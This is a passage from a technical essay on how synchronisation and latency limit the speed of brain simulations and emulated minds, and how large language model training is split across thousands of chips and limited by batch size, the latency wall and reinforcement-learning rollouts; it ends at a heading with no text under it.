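The microcircuit is about a millionth of a human brain, and its speed record does not apply to larger networks. At the 7 bytes per synapse that Schöfmann and colleagues use, its 300 million synapses take up about 2.1 gigabytes, and each Graphcore chip has about 0.9 gigabytes of memory. A model of the macaque visual cortex with 24 billion synapses would need almost 190 chips for the synapses alone. The microcircuit ran slower on eight chips than on four, although a larger network would give each chip more work to do between data exchanges.

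Francesco Cremonesi and Felix Schürmann modelled the performance of brain simulations mathematically in *Understanding Computational Costs of Cellular-Level Brain Tissue Simulations Through Analytical Performance Models* (2020). They compared two simple neuron models with a detailed one and concluded that network latency and memory bandwidth would become severe bottlenecks for all three as the number of neurons grows.

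Processes that finish their work at different times can also cause a measured delay between machines. In *Exploiting network topology in brain-scale simulations of spiking neural networks*, Lober, Diesmann and Kunkel (2026) timed the exchange of spikes in NEST and compared it with a test in which the same computer only sent messages. The exchange took much longer in the simulation, and most of that time was spent waiting for the slowest process.

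Their statistical model shows why this gets worse with size. Suppose the time that a process needs between two exchanges varies around an average μ with a standard deviation σ. The slowest of M processes then takes about μ + ξσ, where ξ grows with M. For normally distributed times, ξ is about 1.8 with 16 processes and 2.6 with 128. Over S exchanges, the simulation takes

S × (μ + ξσ)

even if sending the spikes takes no time at all. A larger network on more machines therefore runs slower although each machine has the same amount of work.

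Their largest test, which had 128 processes with 130,000 neurons each, ran 22.7 times slower than real time, and computation still took most of the time. An average process spent 1.6 milliseconds computing each 0.1 milliseconds of biological time, which alone would make the simulation 16 times slower than real time. A simulation like this runs far below the maximum speed that latency allows, and faster computation can still speed it up.

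### Keeping nearby neurons on nearby machines

The cortex consists of about a hundred areas, and spikes take longer to travel between areas than within them. Lober and colleagues cite a measured speed of about 3.5 metres per second for signals between visual areas in macaques, so a spike needs about 10 milliseconds to travel 35 millimetres. Many simulators assign neurons to machines in turn, regardless of area, to give each machine the same amount of work. Every machine then holds neurons from every area, and the shortest delay within any area determines how often all the machines must exchange spikes.

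Lober and colleagues instead put each area on its own machine. In their test network, the shortest delay was 0.1 milliseconds within an area and 1 millisecond between areas. Spikes within an area stayed on the same machine, so the machines had to exchange spikes only at every tenth step.

This also shortens the time processes spend waiting for each other. A process that is slow in one step may be fast in another, so the differences partly cancel out over ten steps. If step times vary independently, the mean time for ten steps is ten times that for one step, but the standard deviation is only √10 times as large, so total waiting time should fall by 68%. The measured reduction was 48%, because some processes stayed slow for thousands of steps in a row. The time for sending data fell by 76%, since sending a few large messages is more efficient than sending many small ones. Spike delivery became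 25% faster because more of each neuron's targets were on the same machine.

Together, these gains brought the simulation from 22.7 to 15.7 times slower than real time. The minimal delay between machines is now ten times as long, so the limit on speed from the exchange of spikes between them is ten times as high. Most of the run time now goes to the computation within each area, which still has to proceed in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. The test network also had areas of equal size, whereas real areas differ. The other machines would have to wait for one with a large area unless several machines shared that area, and those machines would again have to exchange spikes at every step.

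### Computing ahead and correcting mistakes

A simulation can also exchange spikes less often than the minimal delay requires if it can correct the resulting mistakes. Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *OACM*, let each process continue without waiting for all incoming spikes and keep a record of each neuron's recent states. If a spike arrives late, the process returns the affected neurons to their states at the time it should have arrived and recalculates from there. If a neuron turns out not to have fired, the process sends an "anti-spike", which cancels the effect of the mistaken spike on other neurons.

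Few neurons fire in any step and many delays are much longer than the minimum, so most late messages still arrive before they are needed. In tests on a marmoset brain model with 9.7 million neurons and 37 billion synapses, the processes waited for each other only once every 20 steps. Longer intervals did not speed up the simulation further, because the processes had to recalculate too much.

OACM ran up to 1.4 times as fast as CORTEX, the simulator it is based on. Some of this gain came from faster message passing and better routing, whose effects Feng's team did not test separately. The limit d/t applies only to simulators that wait for every spike, so one that computes ahead could in principle exceed it. OACM is not close to the limit, since its fastest run of the marmoset model was about nine times slower than real time. If a neuron's next state often depended on spikes from the previous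 step, most of the work done ahead would be wasted.

### Analogue and event-driven hardware

BrainScaleS, a system from Heidelberg University, simulates neurons with analogue circuits and does not use time steps. The circuits' voltages follow the same equations as the voltage across a neuron's membrane. The circuits are much smaller and faster than neurons, and the second version, BrainScaleS-2, runs about 1,000 times faster than biology. No processor calculates the voltages, so the system does not have to finish a chain of arithmetic operations before a neuron's state can change.

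Spikes still have to travel between chips. At 1,000 times biological speed, a 0.1-millisecond delay shrinks to 100 nanoseconds, which is exactly the time available for an exchange at the ceiling. A digital simulator can wait for a late message, but an analogue circuit keeps running, so a late spike changes the network's behaviour.

The chips also have limited capacity. Schöfmann and colleagues note that BrainScaleS-2 has 256 synapses per neuron circuit and 131,072 per chip, so the microcircuit would need more than 2,000 chips. BrainScaleS-2's speed of 1,000 times real time therefore cannot be compared with the record speeds for the full microcircuit.

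Intel's Loihi 2 is a digital chip designed for spiking networks. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) reports that Loihi 2 ran a network based on the fruit fly's brain about 3 to 350 times as fast as Brian 2, a simulator for ordinary computers. This comparison doesn't show how fast the simulation ran relative to a living fly's brain.

### The speed of emulated minds

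Some writers expect that computers will one day emulate human minds and run them faster than biological brains. In their technical roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain in real time would take about 10^18 operations per second if simple spiking neurons were enough, and 10^22 if the emulation had to include the electrical behaviour within each neuron. They projected from trends in computer prices that a million dollars would buy the necessary machine in 2019 for simple neurons and in 2033 for detailed ones.

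Estimates of this kind suggest that a mind running ten times as fast needs ten times as many operations per second and costs about ten times as much to run. The economist Robin Hanson uses such a rule in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a society of emulated people. He assumes that an emulation's running cost rises roughly in proportion to its speed over a wide range, but expects it to rise faster beyond some "top cheap speed". He expects typical emulations to run about 1,000 times as fast as humans.

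If cost is proportional to speed, each simulated second costs the same at any speed, since a machine that is ten times as large is needed for a tenth of the time. Synchronisation makes this only approximately true. Suppose that one machine would take a time w to do the work between two exchanges, that P machines divide it perfectly and that they then need a time t for the exchange. The interval takes w/P + t, and P machines are occupied for all of it. The cost is therefore w + P × t, where the second term pays for machines that are waiting. Compared with a very slow simulation, a simulated second costs more by the factor

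1 / (1 − v/c)

where v is the speed and c = d/t is the ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling, the extra cost is only 11%. At half the ceiling, a simulated second costs twice as much, and at nine tenths it costs ten times as much. No amount of money buys a speed above the ceiling, unless the simulator can compute ahead or the exchange itself becomes faster.

If the minimal delay is 0.1 milliseconds and each exchange takes 5 microseconds, a simulation can run at no more than 20 times real time. Hanson's rule would then work well up to about twice real time, and the cost per simulated second would double at ten times real time. These figures are optimistic because they assume that an exchange takes no longer among many machines than among a few and that the work divides evenly.

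Adding hardware has sped up some brain simulations much more than others. CerebroSim's whole-brain model sped up almost in proportion to the number of nodes, so the computer time summed across nodes hardly rose for each simulated second. OACM had less work for each node. When Feng and colleagues tripled the number of nodes for the marmoset model from 58 to 174, the time to simulate 1.5 seconds of activity fell only from 17.99 to 13.01 seconds, so each simulated second took more than twice as much total computer time. For the microcircuit on Graphcore chips, doubling the hardware did not make the simulation any faster.

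Better technology can still reduce the energy needed to run a simulation faster. SpiNNaker used about 0.6 microjoules per spike delivery when it first reached real time, and the Graphcore chips used 0.013 microjoules at 22.7 times real time, although the two measurements do not cover quite the same parts of the machines. Hanson's rule is about how fast to run an emulation on a given kind of hardware, and for that the length of the exchange matters more than the energy per operation.

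At 1,000 times human speed, the machines simulating a network with a minimal delay of 0.1 milliseconds would have to exchange data in 50 nanoseconds just to keep the cost per simulated second at twice the minimum. A message between two of Kauth and colleagues' boards took about 800 nanoseconds. If each brain area had its own group of machines, the exchange between areas could take up to ten times as long, but machines within a group would still have to meet the 50-nanosecond limit. They would also need to be close together, because light travels only 15 metres in that time. But at 7 bytes each, the human brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses would fill the memory of about 780,000 Graphcore chips.

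No one knows whether time steps of 0.1 milliseconds and simple model neurons are enough to reproduce a mind. If an emulation had to exchange signals every 0.01 milliseconds, its maximum speed on the same hardware would be a tenth as high.

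## How one training step is spread over thousands of chips

Training a language model, like simulating a brain, takes many steps that must run in order, but each training step is much larger. A gradient step of a large language model can take more than a second even on thousands of chips, while a step of the fastest microcircuit simulation takes 4.4 microseconds.

### Predicting a whole text at once

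Language models learn mainly in pretraining, a phase in which they predict existing text. Nearly all are transformers, networks that represent each token as a list of numbers and pass these lists through a stack of layers. Most of the arithmetic is multiplying the lists by matrices of parameters, which a chip can do for each token separately. Information passes between tokens only in a part of each layer called attention. A mask restricts attention to the current and earlier tokens, so the model cannot use the token it has to predict.

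Suppose the training text is "The cat sat on the mat" and every word is one token. The model receives the first five words together. At the first position it predicts what follows "The", at the second what follows "The cat", and so on. A wrong prediction, such as "dog" for the second word, does not affect the others, because the second position contains the actual word, "cat". A single forward pass, one run of the input through all layers, therefore produces all five predictions. To generate the last five words itself, the model would need five passes, one after another.

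Attention links the positions in a text, but the computer can still process them all together, one layer at a time. A token's tenth-layer result depends on the ninth-layer results of the tokens before it, which the computer can calculate simultaneously. The number of steps that must run one after another in a forward pass therefore grows with the number of layers, not with the length of the text.

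*Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes training runs at Nvidia with a model of 2 trillion parameters and 164 layers. In the largest run, each gradient step covered 12,288 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 100 million predictions, and the chain of dependent computations ran through the 164 layers once forward and once back. Writing a single answer of 8,192 tokens with the same model would take 8,192 forward passes, so more than 1.3 million layers would have to be computed one after another.

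Chips can even split one text between them if they exchange data for the attention calculation. Fan and colleagues used this method to run the model on sequences of about a million tokens with 512 GPUs.

### One gradient step

After the forward pass, the computer calculates the error from the probability the model gave to each actual next token. The backward pass then works from the last layer to the first and calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would change that error.

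The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, because each matrix multiplication in the forward pass leads to two in the backward pass (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024, *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*). One produces the gradient for the layer's input, which the layer below needs before it can continue. The other produces the gradient for the layer's parameters, which no other layer needs, so chips can calculate it later or send it to other chips while the backward pass goes on.

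In the forward pass, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations, so a whole step takes about six per parameter and token. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this rule, counting only the parameters active for a given token. Nvidia's model uses 130 billion of its 2 trillion parameters for each token, which gives about 8 × 10^19 operations per step. At the speed each GPU reached in the largest run, a single GPU would need about 20 hours for that arithmetic, while 12,288 GPUs need about six seconds.

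Chips that have worked on different examples then add up their gradients with an all-reduce. Finally, the optimiser uses the total to update the parameters, and the next forward pass can begin.

The optimiser also takes up memory. Training with AdamW, a common optimiser, needs at least 16 bytes per parameter for the parameters, their gradients and the optimiser's own data, according to *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026). A small model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs 112 gigabytes, more than the 64 gigabytes on each tile of the Aurora supercomputer's two-tile GPUs. Engineers have to spread large models over many chips just to store them.

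### Four ways to divide the work

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* distinguishes four methods, which differ in how often chips have to communicate.

| Method | What the chips divide | What they exchange | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Examples in the batch | Gradients | Once per gradient step |
| Tensor parallelism | Matrices within a layer | Partial results | After every one or two matrix multiplications |
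| Pipeline parallelism | Layers | Results of the last layer in each stage | At each boundary between stages |
| Expert parallelism | Subnetworks called experts | Data for individual tokens | Before and after the experts in each layer |

In the simplest form of data parallelism, every chip has a complete copy of the model and computes gradients from its own examples without communicating with the others. Each chip then receives about two numbers per parameter, however many tokens it has processed. Vooturi and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters this way on 3,072 tiles. To save memory, each tile stored only a share of the optimiser's data, updated the corresponding parameters and sent them to the others. A batch had about 6.3 million tokens, so each tile processed one sequence of 2,048 tokens per step. To use more tiles, the team would have had to enlarge the batch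 or also divide the work in another way.

Tensor parallelism lets more chips work on the same batch, but they must exchange data before starting the next part of the calculation. Engineers therefore usually restrict it to chips with very fast links. On the system that Fan and colleagues used, the links within each group of 72 GPUs carry 900 gigabytes per second per GPU, while the network between groups carries only 100.

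Pipeline parallelism requires little communication but can leave chips idle. Suppose eight groups of chips, called stages, each hold an eighth of the layers. If the whole batch went through together, only one stage would be working at any time. Engineers therefore cut the batch into microbatches. Once the first stage has finished one microbatch, it passes on the results and starts on the next. The last stage still has to wait for the first microbatch to arrive, and the first stage later waits for the backward pass to return. This idle time is called the pipeline bubble. With p stages and m microbatches, it takes up the following share of the time:

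bubble = (p − 1) / (p − 1 + m)

With eight stages, the bubble falls from 47% with 8 microbatches to 10% with 64. But splitting a batch into more microbatches makes the matrices smaller, and chips process smaller matrices less efficiently. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe a schedule that removes the bubble by calculating parameter gradients during the idle periods. The schedule needs more memory and, for eight stages, at least 15 microbatches.

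Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models. Their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Nvidia's 2-trillion-parameter model has 512 experts per layer and uses ten for each token. A token's data therefore goes to at most ten chips, however many chips share the experts, so Fan and colleagues could divide the experts among 64 GPUs. If the router sends too many tokens to one expert, the other chips have to wait for the chip that holds it.

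Large training runs combine these methods. Epoch AI points out that the data each method moves grows at most in proportion to the number of ways it divides the work, while the total number of chips is the product of those numbers for all the methods. Falcon-180B was trained with 8-way tensor, 8-way pipeline and 64-way data parallelism. Eight GPUs shared the matrices of each stage, and eight stages made up one copy of the model, so a copy took 64 GPUs. With 64 copies working on different examples, the run used 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 GPUs. At 16 bytes for each of the model's 180 billion parameters, a copy would take about 2.9 terabytes of memory, or 45 gigabytes per GPU.

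### Why large matrices hide communication

Moving data delays training only if a chip runs out of arithmetic to do in the meantime. Large matrices provide a lot of arithmetic for each number moved. When a chip multiplies two matrices with d rows and d columns, each of the d² entries in the result takes about d multiplications and d additions, or 2d³ operations in total. The chip reads two matrices and writes one, so it moves only 3d² numbers:

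operations per number moved ≈ 2d³ / 3d² = 2d/3

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that an H100 working with 8-bit numbers spends equal time on arithmetic and memory access when d is about 900. If d is ten times as large, the arithmetic takes ten times as long as the memory access, and the chip can fetch the next data while computing.

Dividing a multiplication among more chips reduces the arithmetic each chip does per byte of data it moves. If eight chips share it by halving all three of its dimensions, each does an eighth of the arithmetic but still moves a quarter of the data. The data each chip exchanges with others also shrinks more slowly than its arithmetic, so as more chips share the same batch, communication eventually takes longer than arithmetic.

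Chips can also send each other parameters during a step. Each GPU in Nvidia's runs stored only a share of most matrices and fetched the rest of each one shortly before using it. It could fetch them in advance because parameters do not change within a step. Fan and colleagues show that the ratio of the time spent using a matrix to the time spent fetching it does not depend on the matrix's size. The ratio grows with the number of tokens that use the matrix, so twice as many tokens give the GPU twice as long to fetch the next one. A training step supplies thousands of tokens per chip.

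*Azure Sets a New Performance Record for LLM Training Benchmark* (azinheidarshenas, 2026), a Microsoft blog post, breaks down a training step of Llama 3.1 405B on 8,192 GPUs, which took about 1.27 seconds. Computation had to wait for the exchanges for tensor parallelism, so the engineers kept them on the fast links within each rack. Gradients travelled between racks while the backward pass continued, and traffic between racks delayed the step by only about 20 milliseconds, or 1.6%.

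### How well the hardware is used

According to Epoch AI, the first transformer was trained on 8 GPUs for 12 hours in 2017, while Llama 3.1 405B took around 16,000 GPUs and about two months. A cluster of this size is only worthwhile if each chip still does nearly as much useful work as it would in a small cluster.

Engineers measure how fully training uses the chips with model FLOPs utilisation, the rate at which the chips do the arithmetic the model requires, divided by their peak speed. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of training data, reports 558 trillion operations per second on each of 128 H100s, 56% of the chip's peak of 989 trillion. For a 7-billion-parameter model on Nvidia's older A100 chips, *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports 53% on 4 nodes and 46% on 64. With 16 times as many nodes, the larger run processed 13.96 times as many tokens per second, an efficiency of 87%.

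In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Nvidia's B300 chips ran at only 21% of their peak speed during steady pretraining, and 18% including the slow periods after restarts. But the B300's peak is 2,250 trillion operations per second, so 21% is still about 470 trillion, not far below the speed of the H100s in *Deep Ignorance*. A low share of the peak can therefore reflect a faster chip or a different model as well as time spent on communication. Engineers measure the slowdown from communication by running the same model on the same type of chip in clusters of different sizes.

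Weak scaling is close to linear in the best of these tests. Fan and colleagues gave every GPU one sequence per step and increased the number of GPUs from 4,096 to 12,288, so the batch tripled. The speed per GPU fell only from 1,079 to 1,060 trillion operations per second, an efficiency of 98%. Vooturi and colleagues also enlarged the batch as they added tiles on Aurora. Efficiency fell to around 90% between 384 and about 1,500 tiles and stayed there up to 12,288. Microsoft's step time hardly changed between 7,168 and 8,192 GPUs, but that is only a seventh more GPUs.

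These results depend on software that keeps communication from delaying computation. Fan and colleagues compared their program with another Nvidia program, Megatron-FSDP, on a shortened version of the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. From 256 to 1,024 GPUs, their program kept 98% efficiency and Megatron-FSDP kept 79%. On 512 GPUs, the time Megatron-FSDP lost waiting for parameters in the backward pass varied between 390 and 932 milliseconds per step. Nearly all of this variation came from waiting for the last GPU in each group, much like the delays Lober and colleagues found in brain simulations.

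Efficiency is somewhat lower when the batch stays the same size as the number of GPUs grows. In their strong-scaling test, Fan and colleagues doubled the number of GPUs from 6,144 to 12,288 and kept the batch at 12,288 sequences. Each step ran 1.83 times as fast, an efficiency of 92%. Each GPU processed one sequence instead of two, so it did less arithmetic for each exchange of gradients.

### Time to reach a fixed target

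MLPerf, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set level of quality. This resembles strong scaling because every cluster must reach the same quality, although the batch size can differ. The table compares results for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. The GB200 times come from Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.0*, which mislabels the minutes as seconds. The times for CoreWeave, a cloud company, come from MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026). The others come from IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷*, a Chinese news report on the November 2026 round. Ironwood is an AI chip designed by Google.

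| Chips | Number of chips | Minutes to target | Speedup | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 | 512 → 8,192 | 27.6 → 3.34 | 8.3 | 52% |
| Nvidia GB300 | 1,024 → 10,240 | 8.03 → 1.38 | 5.8 | 58% |
| Nvidia GB300 (CoreWeave) | 2,048 → 8,192 | 5.54 → 2.02 | 2.7 | 69% |
| Google Ironwood | 2,048 → 8,192 | 5.03 → 1.70 | 3.0 | 74% |

Four times as many GPUs made CoreWeave's training only 2.7 times as fast, although the company calls its scaling "near-linear". Google reports an efficiency of 96% up to 4,096 chips. Doubling the number to 8,192 made training only 1.54 times as fast, an efficiency of 77%.

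These times depend on more than chip speed. The computer maker HPE says in the MLCommons document that it cut the training time for Llama 3.1 405B on a single rack of 72 GPUs from 475 to 50 minutes without adding hardware. It used a smaller batch and shortened the warm-up phase at the start of training. A larger cluster usually needs a larger batch to keep its chips busy, and the model may then need more examples to reach the same quality.

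## What stops training from finishing sooner

A training run is a sequence of gradient steps, and the number of steps is the number of training tokens divided by the number of tokens in a batch. A model that trains on 600 billion tokens in batches of 4 million takes 150,000 steps. With batches of 8 million it would take 75,000, and a cluster twice the size could complete each step in about the same time as before. But larger batches bring smaller and smaller savings, and beyond a certain size they hardly reduce the number of steps needed, so engineers can't keep shortening a run by buying more chips.

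### Gradient noise

The ideal gradient would come from every text the model could learn from. A batch is a random selection of examples, so it gives only an estimate, whose variance is inversely proportional to the batch size. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) describes how this noise affects the speed of training. When the batch is very small, the estimate is mostly noise, so the optimiser can change the parameters only slightly at each step and the errors have to average out over many steps. Doubling the batch then allows a change about twice as large. Once the batch is very large, any two random selections give almost the same gradient, so doubling the batch doubles the computation for very little gain.

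For a single step of the best possible length, they derived the formula

progress = greatest possible progress / (1 + B_noise/B)

Here B is the batch size and B_noise is the gradient noise scale. In its simplest form, the noise scale is the variance of the gradient across examples, summed over all parameters and divided by the squared length of the true gradient. When B equals B_noise, a step makes half as much progress as it would with the true gradient.

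Over a whole run, the number of steps S needed to reach a given level of performance is then

S = S_min + E_min/B

The formula for the number of training steps, E_min/B + S_min, has the same form as Brent's upper bound on running time, W/P + D, with the batch size B in place of the number of processors P. E_min is the number of examples training would need with very small batches, and S_min is the number of steps it would need with an unlimited batch. A larger batch reduces E_min/B, but training still has to take at least S_min steps one after another.

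McCandlish and colleagues call the ratio E_min/S_min the critical batch size. At this size, training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. In their tests on eight tasks, the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about an order of magnitude. That batch ranged from tens of thousands of examples in image recognition to millions of time steps for a program that played the computer game Dota 2. The noise scale also rose during training as the loss, a measure of the model's error, fell.

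### More data allows larger batches

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, measured the trade-off for language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They used batches of 64 to 16,384 sequences, each 512 tokens long, and counted the steps that each batch size took to reach the same loss. For the largest model, their fitted formula is

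steps = 3,897 + 43.4 million / B

which gives the following numbers:

| Batch size (sequences) | Steps | Data used, relative to a batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 173,000 | 1 |
| 2,540 | 21,000 | 1.2 |
| 16,384 | 6,500 | 2.4 |
| Unlimited | 3,900 | Unlimited |

Increasing the batch from 256 to 2,540 sequences shortens the run by a factor of about eight and requires only 20% more data. Increasing it again to 16,384 shortens the run by a further factor of about three but doubles the data required. If the formula also holds for batches larger than those tested, no cluster could train this model to this loss in fewer than about 3,900 steps with the same method.

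Zhang and colleagues define the critical batch size as the point where training needs 20% more data than it would if doubling the batch always halved the number of steps. This is stricter than the 2018 definition, which accepts twice the data. They found that the critical batch size grows with the amount of training data:

B* = 22.91 × D^0.47

B* is measured in sequences of 512 tokens and D in millions of training tokens. The paper labels D as billions, but its forecasts fit only if D is in millions. With both in tokens, the law becomes B* = 17.75 × D^0.47, the form Epoch AI uses. For 100 billion training tokens, the paper's forecast is a batch of about 2.5 million tokens.

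Model size mattered much less. With the amount of data fixed, doubling the number of parameters raised the critical batch size by only about 6%.

According to this law, a hundred times as much data allows a batch about nine times as large, so the run still takes more than eleven times as many steps. Training on more data therefore lengthens the serial chain even at the critical batch size. The experiments used target losses that a small-batch run reaches with at most about 25 billion tokens, so applying the law to trillions of tokens is an extrapolation.

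### Changing the batch size during training

The critical batch size also changes within a run. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured it for OLMo, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. Saved copies from various points in training were each trained for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes. The critical batch size was the largest that did not noticeably raise the loss. It was close to zero at the start, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. The curves looked similar for models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding on model size.

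The gradient noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower than the measured critical batch sizes. The 2018 theory assumes a simpler optimiser than the ones used to train language models, and its simplest formula also assumes that the loss curves equally in every direction. The noise scale is therefore an unreliable way to estimate the critical batch size for language models.

Merrill and colleagues then trained OLMo 1B on 658 billion tokens in three ways. The first run used a constant batch of 1,024 documents, took about 157,000 steps and reached a loss of 2.549. In the second run, they doubled the batch after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion, which cut the steps by 43%, to about 89,000, and gave a slightly better loss of 2.543. The third run, with a constant batch of 4,096 documents, took 75% fewer steps than the first but ended at 2.551. The differences in loss are very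 small, and the first run did slightly better than the other two on question-answering tasks.

More recent work shows that the trade-off also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the parameters. Engineers used to lower it gradually throughout a run, but many now keep it constant for most of the run and lower it only at the end. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* that the 2018 formula fails during this constant phase. As the formula predicts, small batches needed less data to reach a high loss, but large batches needed less data to reach a low one. Each target loss had a minimum batch size that could reach it and a larger one that reached it with the least data. Both sizes grew as the target loss fell. A larger batch late in training can therefore save both steps and data. When Zhou and colleagues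 increased the batch size of a mixture-of-experts model from 2 to 6 million tokens during training, its loss stayed below that of a run with a constant 4 million.

Large batches do worse when a model goes through the same text many times. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a pool of 1 billion tokens. The best batch had only 64 sequences, or 262,000 tokens, while rules for training on fresh text recommend batches about three to five times as large. The best run went through the text 20 times, which takes about 76,000 steps. The lowest loss was 3.12 with batches of 512 sequences, compared with 2.98 with batches of 64. Min thinks the noise of small batches helps keep the model from fitting the repeated text too closely.

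If laboratories run out of fresh text, training could therefore take much longer. Extrapolating from these experiments, Min estimates that a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion different tokens could need more than 20 years of sequential training to get close to its best loss. Even when training time was limited, a small batch on few GPUs sometimes gave a lower loss than a large batch on many.

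### The latency wall

Once the batch has reached its useful limit, engineers can finish sooner only by making each step faster. They can divide the arithmetic of a step among more chips until the step consists of little more than waiting for exchanges between them. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated how large a model could still finish training in a fixed time under these conditions, and Epoch AI gives a short version of the derivation:

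1. A common rule for using computing power efficiently is to train a model with N parameters on 20N tokens. With B tokens per batch, this takes 20N/B steps.
2. Each layer has about two matrix multiplications, and the chips exchange results after each one. The forward and backward passes together therefore need four exchanges per layer, so a step takes at least 4 × layers × latency.
3. All the steps together must fit into the training time t, so (20N/B) × 4 × layers × latency ≤ t.

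Solving for N gives

N ≤ t × B / (80 × layers × latency)

With 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds, a step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so about 1.8 billion steps fit into three months. At 4 million tokens per step, the model could train on about 7 × 10^15 tokens, enough for roughly 400 trillion parameters. Training a model of that size would take about 2 × 10^31 operations, at six operations per parameter per token. Epoch AI calls this limit the latency wall because adding chips cannot raise it.

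Training steps today take much longer than this minimum. Under the same assumptions, the 164-layer model that Fan and colleagues ran on 12,288 GPUs would need at least 6 milliseconds per step, but its steps took about 6 seconds. Exchanges among thousands of chips may also take longer than 9 microseconds.

The wall depends strongly on batch size. Doubling the batch size allows a model with twice as many parameters, which also needs twice as many tokens and therefore four times as many operations. Halving the latency would have the same effect, but Epoch AI notes that latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance. A model with fewer, wider layers would also need fewer exchanges, although researchers have published little on how much this would reduce quality.

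### The earlier limit on efficiency

Limited bandwidth within and between chips makes adding more of them wasteful long before training reaches the latency wall. Epoch AI estimates that this begins at about 2 × 10^28 operations in three months, which corresponds to a model with about 15 trillion parameters if it uses all of them for every token. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with ten times as many parameters needs a hundred times as many operations, but the arithmetic in a single step grows only about tenfold. To finish in the same three months, more chips have to share each step, and eventually moving data takes longer than the arithmetic.

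A laboratory could exceed this limit by paying for chips that are idle much of the time, but that would not get it past the latency wall. Larger batches ease both limits, because they give each chip more arithmetic per exchange and reduce the number of steps. If the critical batch size follows Zhang and colleagues' law, Epoch AI expects efficiency to start falling at about 3 × 10^30 operations instead of 2 × 10^28. The latency wall would also move to larger training runs, because the batch would grow faster with model size than Epoch AI's main estimate assumes.

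In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the largest known training run used about 5 × 10^25 operations and that such runs were growing by a factor of four to five a year. If this growth has continued, the largest runs in late 2026 use about 10^27 operations. That would be a twentieth of the efficiency limit and far below the latency wall, but it is a projection from old data. The 12,288 GPUs in Fan and colleagues' largest test would perform about 10^26 operations in three months. Pretraining can therefore probably still use considerably larger clusters.

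### Reinforcement learning and rollouts

In pretraining, the text already exists, so the chips can process all of it at once. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes after pretraining, the model has to generate the text first. It answers a set of prompts, often several times each, and a scoring system rates the answers. The trainer then changes the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and sends the new parameters to the chips that generate the next answers. An answer, or a sequence of actions such as searches and program runs, is called a rollout.

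A rollout of 40,000 tokens needs 40,000 forward passes, one after another, before the trainer can use it. At 100 tokens per second this takes 400 seconds, so 10,000 updates that each wait for such a rollout would take 46 days, no matter how many other rollouts the chips generate at the same time.

More chips can generate more answers at once, which improves the gradient. This can be worthwhile for complex reinforcement-learning tasks, which McCandlish and colleagues expected to have larger noise scales and therefore larger critical batches. But generating more answers at once does not shorten the training step, and a larger batch is more likely to contain a very long answer.

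Several papers from 2026 measured how much time rollouts take when the trainer waits for all of them. They include *TAILROLL*, *BatchGen*, *ROSE* and *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism*.

| Source | Rollouts' share of training time | Effect of the longest answers |
|---|---|---|
| *TAILROLL* | 50–76% | Chips are idle for 17–57% of rollout time |
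| *BatchGen* | 60–80% | The last 8 or fewer of 256 answers account for 30–80% of rollout time |
| *ROSE* | Over 70% | Three quarters of rollouts finish within 30% of rollout time |
| *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* | 64–82% | The share rises with the maximum answer length |

The chips that are still working also become less efficient, because fewer answers share each read of the parameters from memory. *TIDE* (2026) reports tests in which idle and inefficient chips together wasted 17 to 40% of the GPU hours in each step.

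The rollout stage lasts about as long as it takes to write the longest answer, which is the number of tokens in that answer multiplied by the time per token. *DORA* (2026) points out that more computing power does not shorten this time, because the speed of writing each token depends mainly on memory bandwidth. Engineers could discard the longest answers, but these are often especially useful for learning.

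Idle chips can help finish the remaining answers by sharing the work on each one, which combines their memory bandwidth. In *BatchGen*, this method and less precise arithmetic together reduced rollout time by only 5 to 10%. Extra GPUs helped more in a *ROSE* test in which the model worked through tasks in several rounds with an outside environment. They cut average rollout time from 607 to 435 seconds, partly because the rollouts had been competing for the same chips. The gain is often smaller for tasks that take the model only one answer.

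### Asynchronous training and stale data

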